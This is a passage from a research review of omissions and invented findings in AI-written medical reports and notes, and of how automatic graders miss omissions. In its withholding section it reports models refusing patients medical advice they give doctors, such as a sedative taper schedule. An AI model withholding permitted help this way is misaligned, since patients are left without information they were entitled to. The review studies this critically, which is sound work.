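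They conclude that the information is lost when the model turns its state into words. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a probe gives a graded score, while a report mostly states or denies a finding. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, turning a score with an ROC area of 0.848 into a yes or no lowers the area to at most 0.77. That would account for roughly three-quarters of the drop. Comparing lists of findings is fairer. The probe's list had 2.54 findings per scan and an average recall of 0.491, while the reports mentioned 2.37 and had a recall of 0.338. The reports therefore still missed findings that the probe could recover at a similar rate of reporting.

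The proposed method, SelfCue, puts the probe's list into the prompt after the words "Findings to report". Before each new token, the model scores the possible next tokens with and without the list. SelfCue takes the difference between the two sets of scores and adds it to the scores made with the list, which amplifies the list's influence.

Average recall rose from 0.338 to 0.452 and precision from 0.509 to 0.577. The reports mentioned about as many findings as before (2.40 per scan, when 3.43 were present), so the gain came from naming different findings. The improvement was largest for the rarest findings. Because the average gives every finding equal weight, replacing common findings with rare ones can raise the average without increasing the number of correct statements. The pattern varied between models, and one built on MedGemma-27B went from mentioning 2.26 findings per scan to 2.53.

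The same study contains the most direct measurement so far of a cue suppressing true findings in full reports. The probe's list is sometimes wrong and often incomplete. Liang and colleagues recorded how often one model mentioned findings that were on the list and findings that were not:

| Type of finding | No list in the prompt | List in the prompt | List with exaggerated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
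| On the list and really present | 36.4% | 69.7% | 90.1% |
| On the list but absent | 25.9% | 61.0% | 85.5% |
| Not on the list but really present | 9.5% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Not on the list and absent | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

With the list added, the model mentioned real findings that the list left out less than half as often. It also falsely reported fewer unlisted findings. Treating these averages as hit and false-alarm rates gives a rough d′ of 0.6 both with and without the list, while the threshold c rises from about 1.6 to 2.1. The model therefore discriminated about as well as before but was more reluctant to report anything unlisted. Berbaum's 2015 experiment found the same pattern in radiologists when a nodule was added.

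The model's tendency to leave out unlisted findings was reasonable. Of the training examples that came with a list, half had a complete and correct one and the rest had lists with errors typical of the probe, so an unlisted finding was usually absent. The words "Findings to report" also come close to an instruction to leave out everything else. When the researchers trained another model on SelfCue's reports but never showed it a list, it mentioned 11.2% of the real findings that the list would have left out.

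These results show suppression on average, but they can't show displacement because the table combines lists that contained a false finding with lists that were merely incomplete. Sorting the scans by whether the list included a false finding would be a first step toward testing for displacement, although scans that mislead the probe may also be harder for the model.

### Separate causes or a single threshold

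Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Two Causes, Not One* that omissions and commissions have different causes. If both errors depended only on the threshold, a model could reduce one only by increasing the other. The team tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-7B, small models from 2023, mainly on yes-or-no questions about objects in everyday photographs.

They attribute omissions to the model having too little confidence in the evidence for an object it has registered. In their example, a model answered that a photograph contained no spoon even though its attention was on the spoon. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. They attribute inventions to objects that often appear together in training data. For example, the model also reported a sink that wasn't there when shown a toilet.

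In a further experiment, they strengthened the model's attention to the areas it already weighted most heavily, which made it more likely to answer yes whether or not the object was there. Strengthening attention to the other areas made it more likely to answer no. They think several existing methods for reducing errors also make models more likely to answer yes, which would explain why these methods reduce omissions but add inventions.

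Attention tends to cluster when the object is present and scatter when it is absent, and their own method uses this difference. It strengthens attention in a compact area around the centre of the heavily weighted parts. This mostly strengthens evidence for the object when it is present, but when it is absent, the area also includes parts that push the model towards answering no.

LLaVA's published accuracy and F1 scores on the hardest set of questions are enough to calculate both of its error rates, because half of these questions concern objects that are present. The unmodified model missed about 24% of present objects and reported 9% of absent objects as present. Visual contrastive decoding, an established method, reduced misses to 21% but raised false reports to 21%. The new method reduced misses to 22% and false reports to 6%.

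A single fixed trade-off can't explain a method that reduces both omissions and inventions, so omissions can fall in an evaluation without inventions rising. The two errors may still share a cause, because better discrimination with one unchanged threshold would also reduce both. The attention experiment, in which one change pushed every answer in the same direction, looks like a shift in a shared threshold. The evidence for separate causes is mostly examples such as the spoon and the sink.

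Separate causes would not rule out displacement either. A sink that the model invents because of its training data could still influence what it reports next.

### Possible mechanisms of suppression

Several mechanisms could make a model drop a true finding when a cue or a false finding is added, but little direct evidence supports any of them. Direct evidence would come from an experiment that changes the proposed cause and then counts how many other findings the model drops.

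A model may have learned from its training reports how long a report should be or how many findings it should contain, so that each addition leaves less room for other findings. The nearly constant number of findings in SelfCue's reports fits this idea, but the increase in the MedGemma version does not. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) found that models that had to give several labels for one text strongly favoured one label at each step and suppressed the rest, and that fine-tuning made this more pronounced. That could lead a model to end its list early, though it doesn't imply a fixed total. Shin's results on output scope are indirectly relevant.

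Earlier text can also steer later text, because a model produces each token based on the tokens before it. The edits by Lee and colleagues show this directly for the edited finding. Yu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *AnchorDiff*, suggest that an early mistake can also affect the rest of a report. They observe that words for disease cluster in the first half of generated reports, but a model that learned to describe abnormalities first would produce the same pattern. They did not test what happens after a mistake.

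One diagnosis can explain away the evidence for another. Suppose that pneumonia and fluid each occur in 10% of patients, independently, and that either one always causes a certain shadow, which has no other cause. The shadow raises the probability of fluid to 53%, but learning that the patient has pneumonia lowers it back to 10%. If the pneumonia finding is false, a model that reasons correctly from it will wrongly discount the fluid. GPT-6 Astra may have made a related error when it called the birthmark a bruise, but nobody has tested this mechanism by counting lost findings.

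A cue might instead draw attention away from the rest of the image. *HERO* (2026) describes several models that, given an intensive-care X-ray with five abnormalities, concentrated on the medical devices and left out findings in the lungs. Wang and colleagues measured attention in a model that diagnosed before writing. It gave 14.4% of its attention to the scan while diagnosing, and its reports included 47.3% of the real findings. A model that wrote the report directly gave the scan 5.0% of its attention and included 22.2% of the findings. The first model's attention to the scan fell to about the same level once it began writing. A model can apparently write a fuller report without attending much to the scan as it writes, provided it has already decided what to include.

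Finally, a first positive finding may raise the threshold for the next. SelfCue's list raised the threshold for unlisted findings, but the list was in the prompt, and the model was trained to rely on it. A finding that the model states on its own may not have the same effect. In Banerjee's experiment, the added X-ray lowered the threshold instead.

| Mechanism | What should happen if it is responsible | Direct support |
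|---|---|---|
| Learned length or number of findings | Each added finding costs about one other, related or not, and requiring a longer report brings it back | None |
| Earlier text steers later text | A false finding causes more losses when it comes first in the report than when it comes last | For the edited finding, not for others |
| One diagnosis explains away another | Only findings that share evidence with the false one disappear | None |
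| Attention drawn to the cue | An equally prominent but meaningless mark causes the same losses, and probes recover the true finding less well | None for cues, though changing attention does change answers about objects |
| Stricter threshold after a first positive | False alarms for other findings fall as well, while d′ and probe accuracy stay the same | For a list in the prompt, not for a finding the model states itself |

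Lee's decision-first model could help separate several of these explanations. A researcher could force a false yes early in the checklist, then record the probability of yes for each later finding, both on scans where that later finding is present and on scans where it is absent. If the probability fell by a similar amount for every finding, present or absent, that would suggest a stricter threshold. If it fell only for findings whose evidence overlaps with that of the false one, explaining away would be more likely. If the later answers stayed the same but true findings still disappeared from the report, they would have to be lost during writing, possibly because of a limit on length.

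## Counts of missed and invented findings

Other researchers have counted the errors in models' answers without adding a cue or changing anything inside the model. They disagree about whether missed or invented findings are more common.

In three studies, models erred much more by omission than by commission. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) asked models for advice on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Omissions made up 76.6% of errors in the first version of the study, which tested 31 models, and more than 80% of severe errors in the latest version, from 2026. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) asked medical questions that a cautious model might not answer fully, and all six models scored worse for omission than for commission. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) checked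 notes that GPT-4 wrote from consultation transcripts and found 1,712 omitted sentences and 191 sentences with invented content.

Inventions outnumbered omissions in two other studies. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, counted 44,888 errors in answers about chest X-rays, of which 50.3% were inventions and 30.2% omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial AI scribes, which turn consultations into doctors' notes, and found 618 errors. Of these, 29.3% were additions, 23.1% were omissions, and 33.5%, the largest group, were facts recorded wrongly.

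| Study | Models | What counts as an omission | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 20 language models and 4 clinical tools that search medical sources | An appropriate action missing from the advice | Gemini models, using doctors' ratings of each action |
| Gringras | Six, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 | Missing key information, scored from 0 to 4 per answer | Claude Opus 4.6, using a doctor's rubric |
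| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | A clinically relevant transcript sentence missing from the note | Two doctors per note, with a senior clinician settling disagreements |
| Wang and Li | Six, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 | A labelled finding missing from the answer | Gemini for five models, a keyword program for GPT-5.1 |
| Fox and colleagues | Three unnamed scribes | A fact missing from the note that the judges agree should be there | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements |

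Wu and colleagues and Gringras looked for missing advice, not missing findings, so their results are less relevant to a model that reports on a scan. Most of the judges were language models, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that these are close to chance at spotting omissions in clinical notes. But the grader in Wu's study had a list of expected actions, and it agreed with doctors (a kappa of 0.80) about as closely as the doctors agreed with each other (0.78).

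### Chances to make each error

Part of the disagreement comes from how many chances a task gives a model to make each error. Wang and Li used 856 chest X-rays with labels for 12 possible findings. The average X-ray had 1.6 of these findings and lacked 10, with the rest uncertain. A model therefore had about six times as many chances to invent a finding as to omit one.

Each X-ray received 18 answers, from six models and three prompts. Across all answers, the models omitted 13,542 findings, about 54% of the real findings they could have omitted, and invented 22,560, about 15% of the absent findings they could have invented. So although they invented more findings than they omitted, they were more likely to omit a real finding than to invent an absent one. These percentages are rough, because the judge could also count inventions that were not among the 12 findings.

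The prompts also affected the totals. One asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that might explain the image. Most patients will not have most of the diseases on such a list, and this prompt produced 8,375 inventions, more than a third of the total. Another prompt asked a yes-or-no question about a single finding. Gemini counted 3,511 omissions in five models' answers to this prompt, although the correct answer was yes to only about 3,380 of their questions, so it apparently also counted omissions of findings that the question had not asked about.

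Medical advice gives models more chances to omit. For each of Wu and colleagues' 100 cases, three doctors rated a list of possible actions. A model makes an omission whenever it leaves out an action they rated appropriate, but it makes a commission only if it recommends one they rated inappropriate. A model that recommended nothing would make only omissions, which the researchers calculated could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the real systems. In the other 63%, then, no omission could count as severe.

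The counts also depend on how readily a model reports findings. In Wang and Li's study, Gemini 3 Flash invented 6,143 findings and omitted 1,061. BiomedCLIP, which picks labels from a list instead of writing text, invented 1,794 and omitted 2,836. When Wang and Li combined the six models by voting, inventions fell by up to 84.8% but omissions rose, as we would expect from a stricter threshold.

Models most often invented common findings, such as lung opacity and fluid around the lungs. The findings they missed most were rarer, including fractures (75.0%) and collapsed lungs (71.2%). A report that invents fluid and misses a fracture therefore does not necessarily show displacement, because a model that tends to report common findings and omit rare ones would make both errors even if neither affected the other. Lee's CT experiments showed that a model can have such a tendency, since a model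 with the default threshold seldom marked rare findings as present even when it had partly recognised them.

### Two rates with different denominators

Asgari and colleagues report an omission rate of 3.45% (1,712 omitted sentences out of 49,590 in the transcripts) and a hallucination rate of 1.47% (191 sentences with invented content out of 12,999 in the notes). Because the denominators differ, the rates don't show that omissions were a little over twice as common as inventions. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites both rates as if they applied to the note sentences, but 3.45% of those would be only about 450 omissions.

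Counting errors per note avoids this problem. The average note had 3.8 omissions and 0.4 inventions, a ratio of about nine to one. The 3.45% omission rate is low partly because its denominator includes every sentence of the conversation, clinically relevant or not.

The doctors rated an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. By this standard, 44% of inventions were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that there were still more major omissions (286) than major inventions (84).

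That order varied by prompt. Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments, each with 25 notes. One of their best prompts produced two major inventions, no major omissions and 54 minor omissions, so omissions outnumbered inventions only when minor errors were included.

### What an answer has to include

The number of omissions depends on what researchers expect an answer to include, and they set that standard differently. Wu and colleagues expected a comprehensive consultation. Their grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, and many omissions were counselling or follow-up steps that some doctors would not expect in a reply. This probably inflates the count of minor omissions more than severe ones, because an omission counted as severe only if all three doctors gave the action the highest rating.

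Wang and Li checked findings against the original radiologist's report and the labels a program had extracted from it. If the radiologist left out a real but unimportant finding, a model that reported it would appear to have invented it.

Fox and colleagues used a much stricter standard. Claude Opus 5 searched each note 12 times for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each one and were told to reject it if they could defend doing so. They rejected omissions more often than fabrications, upholding 78 of 1,284 possible omissions (6.1%) and 97 of 395 possible fabrications (24.6%).

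A judge can check an invented fact against the transcript, but deciding whether a missing fact matters takes more judgement. GPT-5.5, one of the two judges, later reviewed 40 of the rejected omissions. It classed the missing fact as unimportant in 17 cases, not required in that kind of note in 9, and present elsewhere in the note in 10. It marked only three of the rejections as wrong, though it was partly reviewing its own verdicts.

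The instruction to the judges had a large effect on the number of errors counted. Fox and colleagues gave one judge the same 1,295 candidate errors twice. It upheld 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% when asked to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

Earlier audits by human reviewers found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in AI-written notes. Fox and colleagues found 23.1% and argue that differences in method could explain the gap. However, the judges' strictness seems to explain little of it, because omissions made up 22.3% of errors under the strict instruction and 28.2% under the lenient one.

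Their search method may matter more. Only one of the 11 searches for a specific type of error looked for omissions, and an error found by two searches counted twice. They did not measure how this affected the results. When they counted notes instead of errors, the difference nearly disappeared. They found an omission in 15.4% of notes, compared with 18% in a pilot study where doctors reviewed their own AI-drafted notes. Their low share of omissions may therefore come mainly from counting more errors of other kinds.

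Which error is most common can also depend on the cut-off used to count it. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a test of AI scribes from 20 approved vendors on the same two simulated consultations. Nine of the scribes invented information, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one consultation, but only six did so in both. The auditor's summary uses the figure of six, which makes missing information the least common of the three problems instead of the most common. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) repeats the lower figure as 30% of vendors and notes that the results apply to tools in use through summer 2025.

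### Withholding and failing to notice

A model may omit information it has because its training discourages sharing it. To measure this kind of omission, Gringras wrote 60 medical scenarios, most of which set the best medical answer against a model's likely caution. He kept scenarios of this kind only if at least four models had responded cautiously to them in a pilot. The high omission scores therefore partly reflect how he chose the scenarios, and they don't show how often models withhold information in ordinary use.

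The omission and commission scores are also hard to compare because omission runs from 0 to 4 and commission from 0 to 3. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.79 for omission and 0.16 for commission, a clear difference even allowing for the different scales. Mistral Large averaged 0.86 and 0.61, which are nearly equal as shares of the maximum scores (about 22% and 20%). GPT-5.2's omission score of 1.13 includes empty answers, which were each scored 4, and falls to 0.64 without them. Most of the empty answers in the main experiment had used up the output allowance, so the model may have reached the limit before writing anything.

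The choice of judge affects the omission score even more. On the same 767 answers, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average omission score of 1.06 and Gemini 3 Flash gave 0.15. Gemini's rubric capped the score at 1 whenever an answer offered a concrete way forward, so a refusal that sent the patient to an emergency department could score well. Two doctors who used the same rubric gave scores similar to Gemini's. If omission scores are this low, the models might not do worse on omission than on commission.

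To test whether models withhold advice they know how to give, Gringras wrote 22 pairs of scenarios, with a patient asking in one and a doctor asking about the same problem in the other. In one pair, a patient who has taken the sedative alprazolam for three years has ten days of pills left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule in all five answers when the patient asked how to reduce the dose safely, but gave one in all five when a psychiatrist asked about the same situation. Its refusals were therefore evidently not due to a lack of knowledge.

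Llama 4 Maverick scored poorly with both patients (2.53) and doctors (2.15), which suggests that it lacked much of the necessary knowledge. Across the five models that Gringras could compare, answers to doctors included an average of 82.0% of the important steps that conflict with a model's caution, while answers to patients included 68.9%. For other important steps, the averages were 72.9% for doctors and 71.2% for patients. We would expect this pattern if models withheld specific information from patients. If they simply gave doctors fuller answers, both kinds of step should have increased.

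The test is limited because the paired questions differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail, as well as in who was asking. Gringras also could not observe how developers had trained the models. He ranked them by how much safety training they had apparently received, but this ranking did not predict how much they withheld from patients.

A model can withhold a finding even when no false finding is present. This is closer to what happened in Shin's experiment, where models left out an emergency that the prompt stated in plain words, than to missing something on a scan. A count that combines withheld and undetected findings can't show whether a model needs to recognise more or report more of what it recognises.

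### Whether both errors occur in the same cases

Even accurate totals do not show whether omissions and inventions occur in the same reports. Suppose that, in a set of 100 reports, a model omits a finding in 40 and invents a finding in 40. Both errors could occur in the same 40 reports, or they could never occur together. If the errors were unrelated, we would expect about 16 reports to have both.

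A larger overlap still wouldn't show displacement. Suppose half of 100 scans are easy, with a 10% chance of each error, and half are hard, with a 70% chance of each. The model will make each error in about 40 reports and both in about 25, even if the two errors are independent within each group.

Comparing whole systems does not solve this problem, because a system that is better or worse in general could change both errors without either affecting the other. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, several cooperating models gave advice on stroke treatment with fewer hallucinations than a single model (20.6% compared with 33.6%) and fewer omissions (24.5% compared with 38.5%). When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing each note, major inventions rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared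 with an earlier prompt.

Some mistakes are both an omission and an invention. One of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an allergy drug, perhaps because the names are similar. Counting such mistakes as both errors would increase the overlap, but a mix-up of names is not displacement, because a single mistake produces both errors.

None of these studies appears to report how many answers contain both errors, only one or neither. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario found that 9 of the 20 scribes invented information and 17 missed mental-health details, so at least six made both errors, though possibly in different notes.

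Researchers could work out a joint distribution of missed and invented findings from existing data. Fox and colleagues released all 618 errors, and Gringras kept both scores for 540 answers. The scribe errors seem to cluster, because only 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) have any. It is unclear how strongly they cluster, because the list contains repeats. It has between about 265 and 529 distinct errors, depending on how Fox and colleagues grouped the repeats. If errors were spread at random, 265 would affect about 37% of notes and 529 would affect about 61%. These figures combine every type of error. The strict judges had already removed most of the possible omissions, so a table built from this data would miss many notes with both kinds of error.

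Any table of these counts should cover whole documents. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found signs that different types of error occur in different parts of a summary, so a section-by-section count could miss a link between those types.

One reason for the lack of joint data may be that researchers study omissions much less than inventions. In *Dont ignore omissions!* (February 2026), Reiter described a quick search of papers from two large conferences on language processing. At ACL 2025, 96 papers mentioned "hallucination" and none mentioned "omission". At EMNLP 2025, the numbers were 64 and 1. In an archive of papers up to early 2024, the ratio was about five to one. The search probably exaggerates the gap, since it would miss papers that discuss omissions under terms such as "recall" or "coverage".

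Reiter suggests that researchers may prefer to study inventions because they are easier to measure than omissions. Researchers can find inventions by splitting a text into separate claims and checking each one. Before they can find omissions, they need to decide what the text should have contained, which depends on its purpose and usually requires an expert.

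## Whether automatic graders notice what is missing

LLM judges, which are language models that grade another model's output, did much of the counting in the studies above. If judges detect invented findings but miss omitted ones, a model that drops a true finding and adds a false one will appear only to have added the false one.

### A claim to check and a gap to find

Omissions are harder to check than inventions because they leave no sentence to compare with the source. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) lists three steps at which a judge can go wrong: reviewing the whole record, deciding which facts matter, and checking whether the summary covers them.

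Models have trouble noticing missing text even when they don't need to judge what matters. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an earlier test, AbsenceBench, which gave models an original document and an edited copy side by side. The models found inserted text with an F1 of 86% to 99.5%, but their scores for deleted text were 57% lower on average. The AbsenceBench paper suggests this is because missing text leaves no tokens for a model's attention mechanism to attend to. When a placeholder was put in each gap, the models recovered much of the loss. This can't help a model judge real reports, because placing the placeholders requires knowing where the gaps are.

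### One planted error per note

The team that audited the three AI scribes then tested whether judges can find omissions in clinical notes. They needed notes that were each missing one known fact, which were hard to make because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the team tried to remove a fact completely, 44% of the attempts failed a check, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

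The final test used 495 pairs of notes. In each pair, one note was complete when checked against a list of facts drawn from the transcript, and the other had one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. The researchers tried eight simple judge designs, all using the same GPT-family model. They differed in whether the judge checked completeness as well as accuracy, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

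The judges rated the flawed note below the unflawed version in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, and in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%.

In practice, a judge sees one note and has no second version to compare it with. Its performance is then usually measured by the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen flawed note as worse than a randomly chosen sound one. The best of the eight designs had an AUC of 0.575 for omissions and 0.811 for wrong statements in MEDEC, a separate set of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the MEDEC texts come without a transcript and the judge had to spot errors from medical knowledge alone.

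One possible remedy is to tell the judge that a note must be accurate "and complete". On the MEDEC texts, this raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. MEDEC contains no omissions, so the new instruction gave the judge nothing more to find and only made it more likely to flag a note. At the same false-alarm rate of 10%, the judge detected the same share of errors with either prompt.

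The instruction had much the same effect on notes that did have omissions. The d′ values in this table are our own estimates from the published rates:

| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes or no | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.0 |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.2 |
| Accuracy and completeness, average of eight scores | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
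| Separate check of each fact on a list | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| One prompt that lists and checks the facts, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

The near-chance results depend partly on the model and its settings. The eight designs ran without reasoning and with a tight limit on answer length. A Gemini judge with one of the same prompts flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of complete ones. Reasoning also helped the GPT judge find omissions, but it helped at least as much with invented content, so the gap between the two kinds of error remained.

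Doctors may not share this weakness. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, reviewing doctors caught roughly a quarter to a third of planted omissions and about the same share of planted factual errors.

### Turning a gap into a question

In both methods that worked, the judge lists the facts that the transcript establishes and then checks whether the note contains each one, instead of answering the open question "is anything missing?" The researchers designed one method as a chain of separate steps. The other came from an automatic search for better prompts. The search tested prompts without letting the model reason, and the winning prompt became useful only when the researchers let the model reason through its steps.

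The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement. On a smaller set of pairs, a judge that gave one overall score ranked 57% of omission pairs correctly without a list of facts and 63% with one. Checking each fact separately raised this to 79%.

Averaging the separate answers loses much of that gain. A note has about 38 facts to check, so one missing fact barely changes the share covered. That share averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, flagging notes whose share fell below a cut-off caught 7.6% of the omissions. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% from the same answers. An evaluation that reports only average coverage could likewise miss a cue that makes a model drop one important finding.

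A checklist of source facts has the opposite weakness. It can miss a false statement, because adding one doesn't reduce how much of the source a note covers. The separate-check method correctly ranked only 66% of pairs with added or altered facts, compared with 94% for the best simple judge. Anyone using it to study both omissions and false statements needs a second judge for accuracy. The single long prompt avoided this problem and ranked 98% correctly.

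Both methods failed when a fact missing from one section of the note appeared under another heading. They also needed new thresholds on real notes from commercial scribes, where their false alarm rates rose to 22% and 44%. The researchers sell evaluation software, and the only clinician who checked the judges' decisions was one of them. They did release the planted errors and the judges' answers on them.

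### Answer keys with gaps of their own

An automatic grader could avoid searching the source if someone supplied a complete list of what the answer should contain, but models are unreliable at repairing such lists. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took lists of synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, added two wrong words to some and removed two correct words from others, then asked models to correct them. Two small Qwen models caught 71% and 86% of the added words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger Qwen model restored 37.5%, but it also proposed an average of 5.5 extra words for lists that needed none.

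Some of those extra words may have been correct, because WordNet leaves out some synonyms. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a list of 15 words and a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter", for which words belonged in the answer. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the wrong entries and restored 64% of the missing ones, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the complete answers. Chen and colleagues subtract 54% from 64% and conclude that they cannot distinguish its recovery of omissions from its habit of adding words. The subtraction seems too harsh, since adding any word to a complete answer is easier than naming the particular word that is missing. GPT-5.1 apparently did find many omissions, but someone would have to check its additions.

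These models answered without reasoning. In a related task, where GPT-5.1 had to write the whole answer itself, reasoning let it apply the rule to one word at a time and raised its F1 from 0.67 to 0.98. No comparable rule determines everything a radiology report should contain.

A grader using an incomplete answer key counts some correct answers as made up. This could happen in Wang and Li's study when a radiologist had left out a real finding. Such gaps are common. The team that planted the omissions audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found that every note differed materially from its transcript, with missing facts the most common discrepancy.

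A grader can miss suppression entirely if its answer key is incomplete. Suppose a patient has fluid around the lungs and a rib fracture, but the radiologist's report, which serves as the key, mentions only the fluid. Without a cue, a model reports both. With a misleading note about pneumonia, it reports the fluid and pneumonia but drops the fracture. The grader gives both answers the same score because each has one finding that matches the report, one that doesn't, and no omissions. Yet the second answer has replaced a true finding with a false one. If the model had dropped the fracture without adding pneumonia, its score would have improved.

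### Deciding which gaps matter

A good summary leaves out most of a patient's record, so a grader has to judge which omissions matter. Graders disagree about this. When two leading models graded the severity of the same clinical details, they agreed at a kappa of only 0.18. Agreement was 0.66 when graders used a written rubric, though that comparison also involved different models and more items.

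OmitEHR learns which details matter from doctors' past summaries. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 hospital admissions and had GPT-5-mini label which sentences in each patient's notes were reflected, at least indirectly, in the doctor's summary of the stay. They then trained a small model to predict those labels. For a new patient, the small model ranks every sentence in the notes by how likely a doctor is to include its content. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers the top 100 sentences, and OmitEHR flags any that are missing as possible omissions.

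Two clinicians reviewed 250 candidates, the ten highest-ranked for each of 25 summaries. They did the same for a pipeline that used GPT-5-mini to score importance.

| Candidates judged to be meaningful omissions | OmitEHR | LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| By both clinicians | 28.4% | 6.8% |

The clinicians often disagreed. Of the candidates that at least one clinician accepted, both accepted only half of those from OmitEHR and a fifth of those from the pipeline. The review included no sentences that the summary already covered or that were plainly unimportant, so it can't show how readily the clinicians accepted false candidates.

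The percentages measure how many of the candidates were real omissions, not how many of the real omissions OmitEHR found. Measuring the latter would have required the clinicians to read about 580 sentences per admission. The top 100 sentences contained on average only 52% of those labelled as worth including, so many omissions could have escaped the check. The method also learns doctors' habits, so if doctors routinely leave out a type of finding that matters, Lin and colleagues' model will rank it low.

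### Comparing a report with a radiologist's

Automatic graders usually compare an AI-written radiology report with one written by a radiologist. The oldest scores measure how much the wording overlaps, which can reward a model for leaving findings out. For example, if a 50-word reference report has five words about a collapsed lung and 45 about normal anatomy, a report that copies the 45 and omits the collapsed lung has a word-overlap F1 of 0.95. A 50-word report that describes the collapsed lung correctly but shares only 25 words with the reference scores 0.5.

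Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this problem in *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*. They trained a vision-language model to report on chest X-rays and tested different ways of choosing its words on 2,000 images. When the model always chose the most likely next word, only 0.3% of its reports (about six) were unique, and most were generic descriptions of normal findings. With a similar method called beam search, 0.5% were unique. The two methods used only 22 to 38 different terms, yet they scored highest on BERTScore (0.78), which compares words by meaning, and on ROUGE, which measures word overlap. More random word choice made nearly every report unique but lowered BERTScore to 0.69–0.73.

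The lower scores may partly reflect real errors, because random choice can also introduce them. Parikh and colleagues measured changes in vocabulary, and clinicians have not yet checked whether the lost terms correspond to important omissions. But six standard reports cannot adequately describe 2,000 patients, so a score that ranks them first is a poor measure of what a model leaves out. RaTEScore, a measure designed for radiology, also ranked them joint first.

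A better approach is to compare findings instead of words. *RadMatch*, by Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to extract the findings from both reports, match those that describe the same thing, and grade the differences. It counts missed and unsupported findings separately. When radiologists reviewed the results for 60 studies, they confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors. They agreed less often with the ratings of importance, keeping the "significant" rating for only 75 of the 100 errors that had received it.

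Counting both missed and unsupported findings matches radiologists' judgements better than counting either alone. On ReXVal, a set of chest X-ray reports, the number of missed findings had a Kendall correlation (which compares rankings) of 0.73 with the radiologists' error totals, the number of unsupported findings had 0.50, and the two together had 0.79. Asking the same language model directly for the number of significant errors worked about as well, at 0.81, but extracting the findings lets a researcher see which ones are missing.

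RadMatch's individual matches are more useful than its totals for studying displacement. It matches two descriptions of the same abnormality even if the diagnoses differ, so it would record a birthmark described as a bruise as one incorrect finding rather than one lost and one invented. However, its total for missed findings includes these incorrect matches, so a researcher would have to separate them from findings the report omits. RadMatch would also miss the suppressed rib fracture in the earlier example, because Corbière and colleagues treat anything the reference leaves out as absent from the patient.

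A reference report makes omissions easier to find but may not remove the difficulty. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* by Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), GPT-4.1 added one to three false findings to radiology reports or removed one to three real ones. Judges given the original report found most of the added findings but undercounted the missing ones when there was more than one. Their counts had a Kendall's correlation of 0.87 to 0.91 with the number added and 0.74 to 0.75 with the number removed. For naturally occurring errors in another set of reports, agreement with radiologists was about equal for the two types (0.52 to 0.59). The difference may therefore be small for ordinary reports, but a judge that undercounts multiple omissions would understate the effect of a cue that suppresses more than one finding.

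### How a grader can hide suppression

We can estimate how much of a real effect a grader would record. Let h be the share of reports with an omission that it flags, and f the share of complete reports that it flags by mistake. If these rates stay the same with and without the cue, then

recorded increase in omissions = (h − f) × real increase in omissions

In the worked example at the start, the cue raised the share of lost findings by 12.5 points over a plain rerun. The best simple judge of clinical notes had an h of 8.3% and an f of 6.5%, so it would record an increase of only 0.2 points. The same judge caught 51.3% of the wrong statements in MEDEC with 10% false alarms. If no report had a false finding before the cue and half had one afterwards, it would record an increase of about 21 points instead of 50. A researcher relying on this judge would conclude that the cue makes the model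 invent findings but barely increases how many correct ones it drops.

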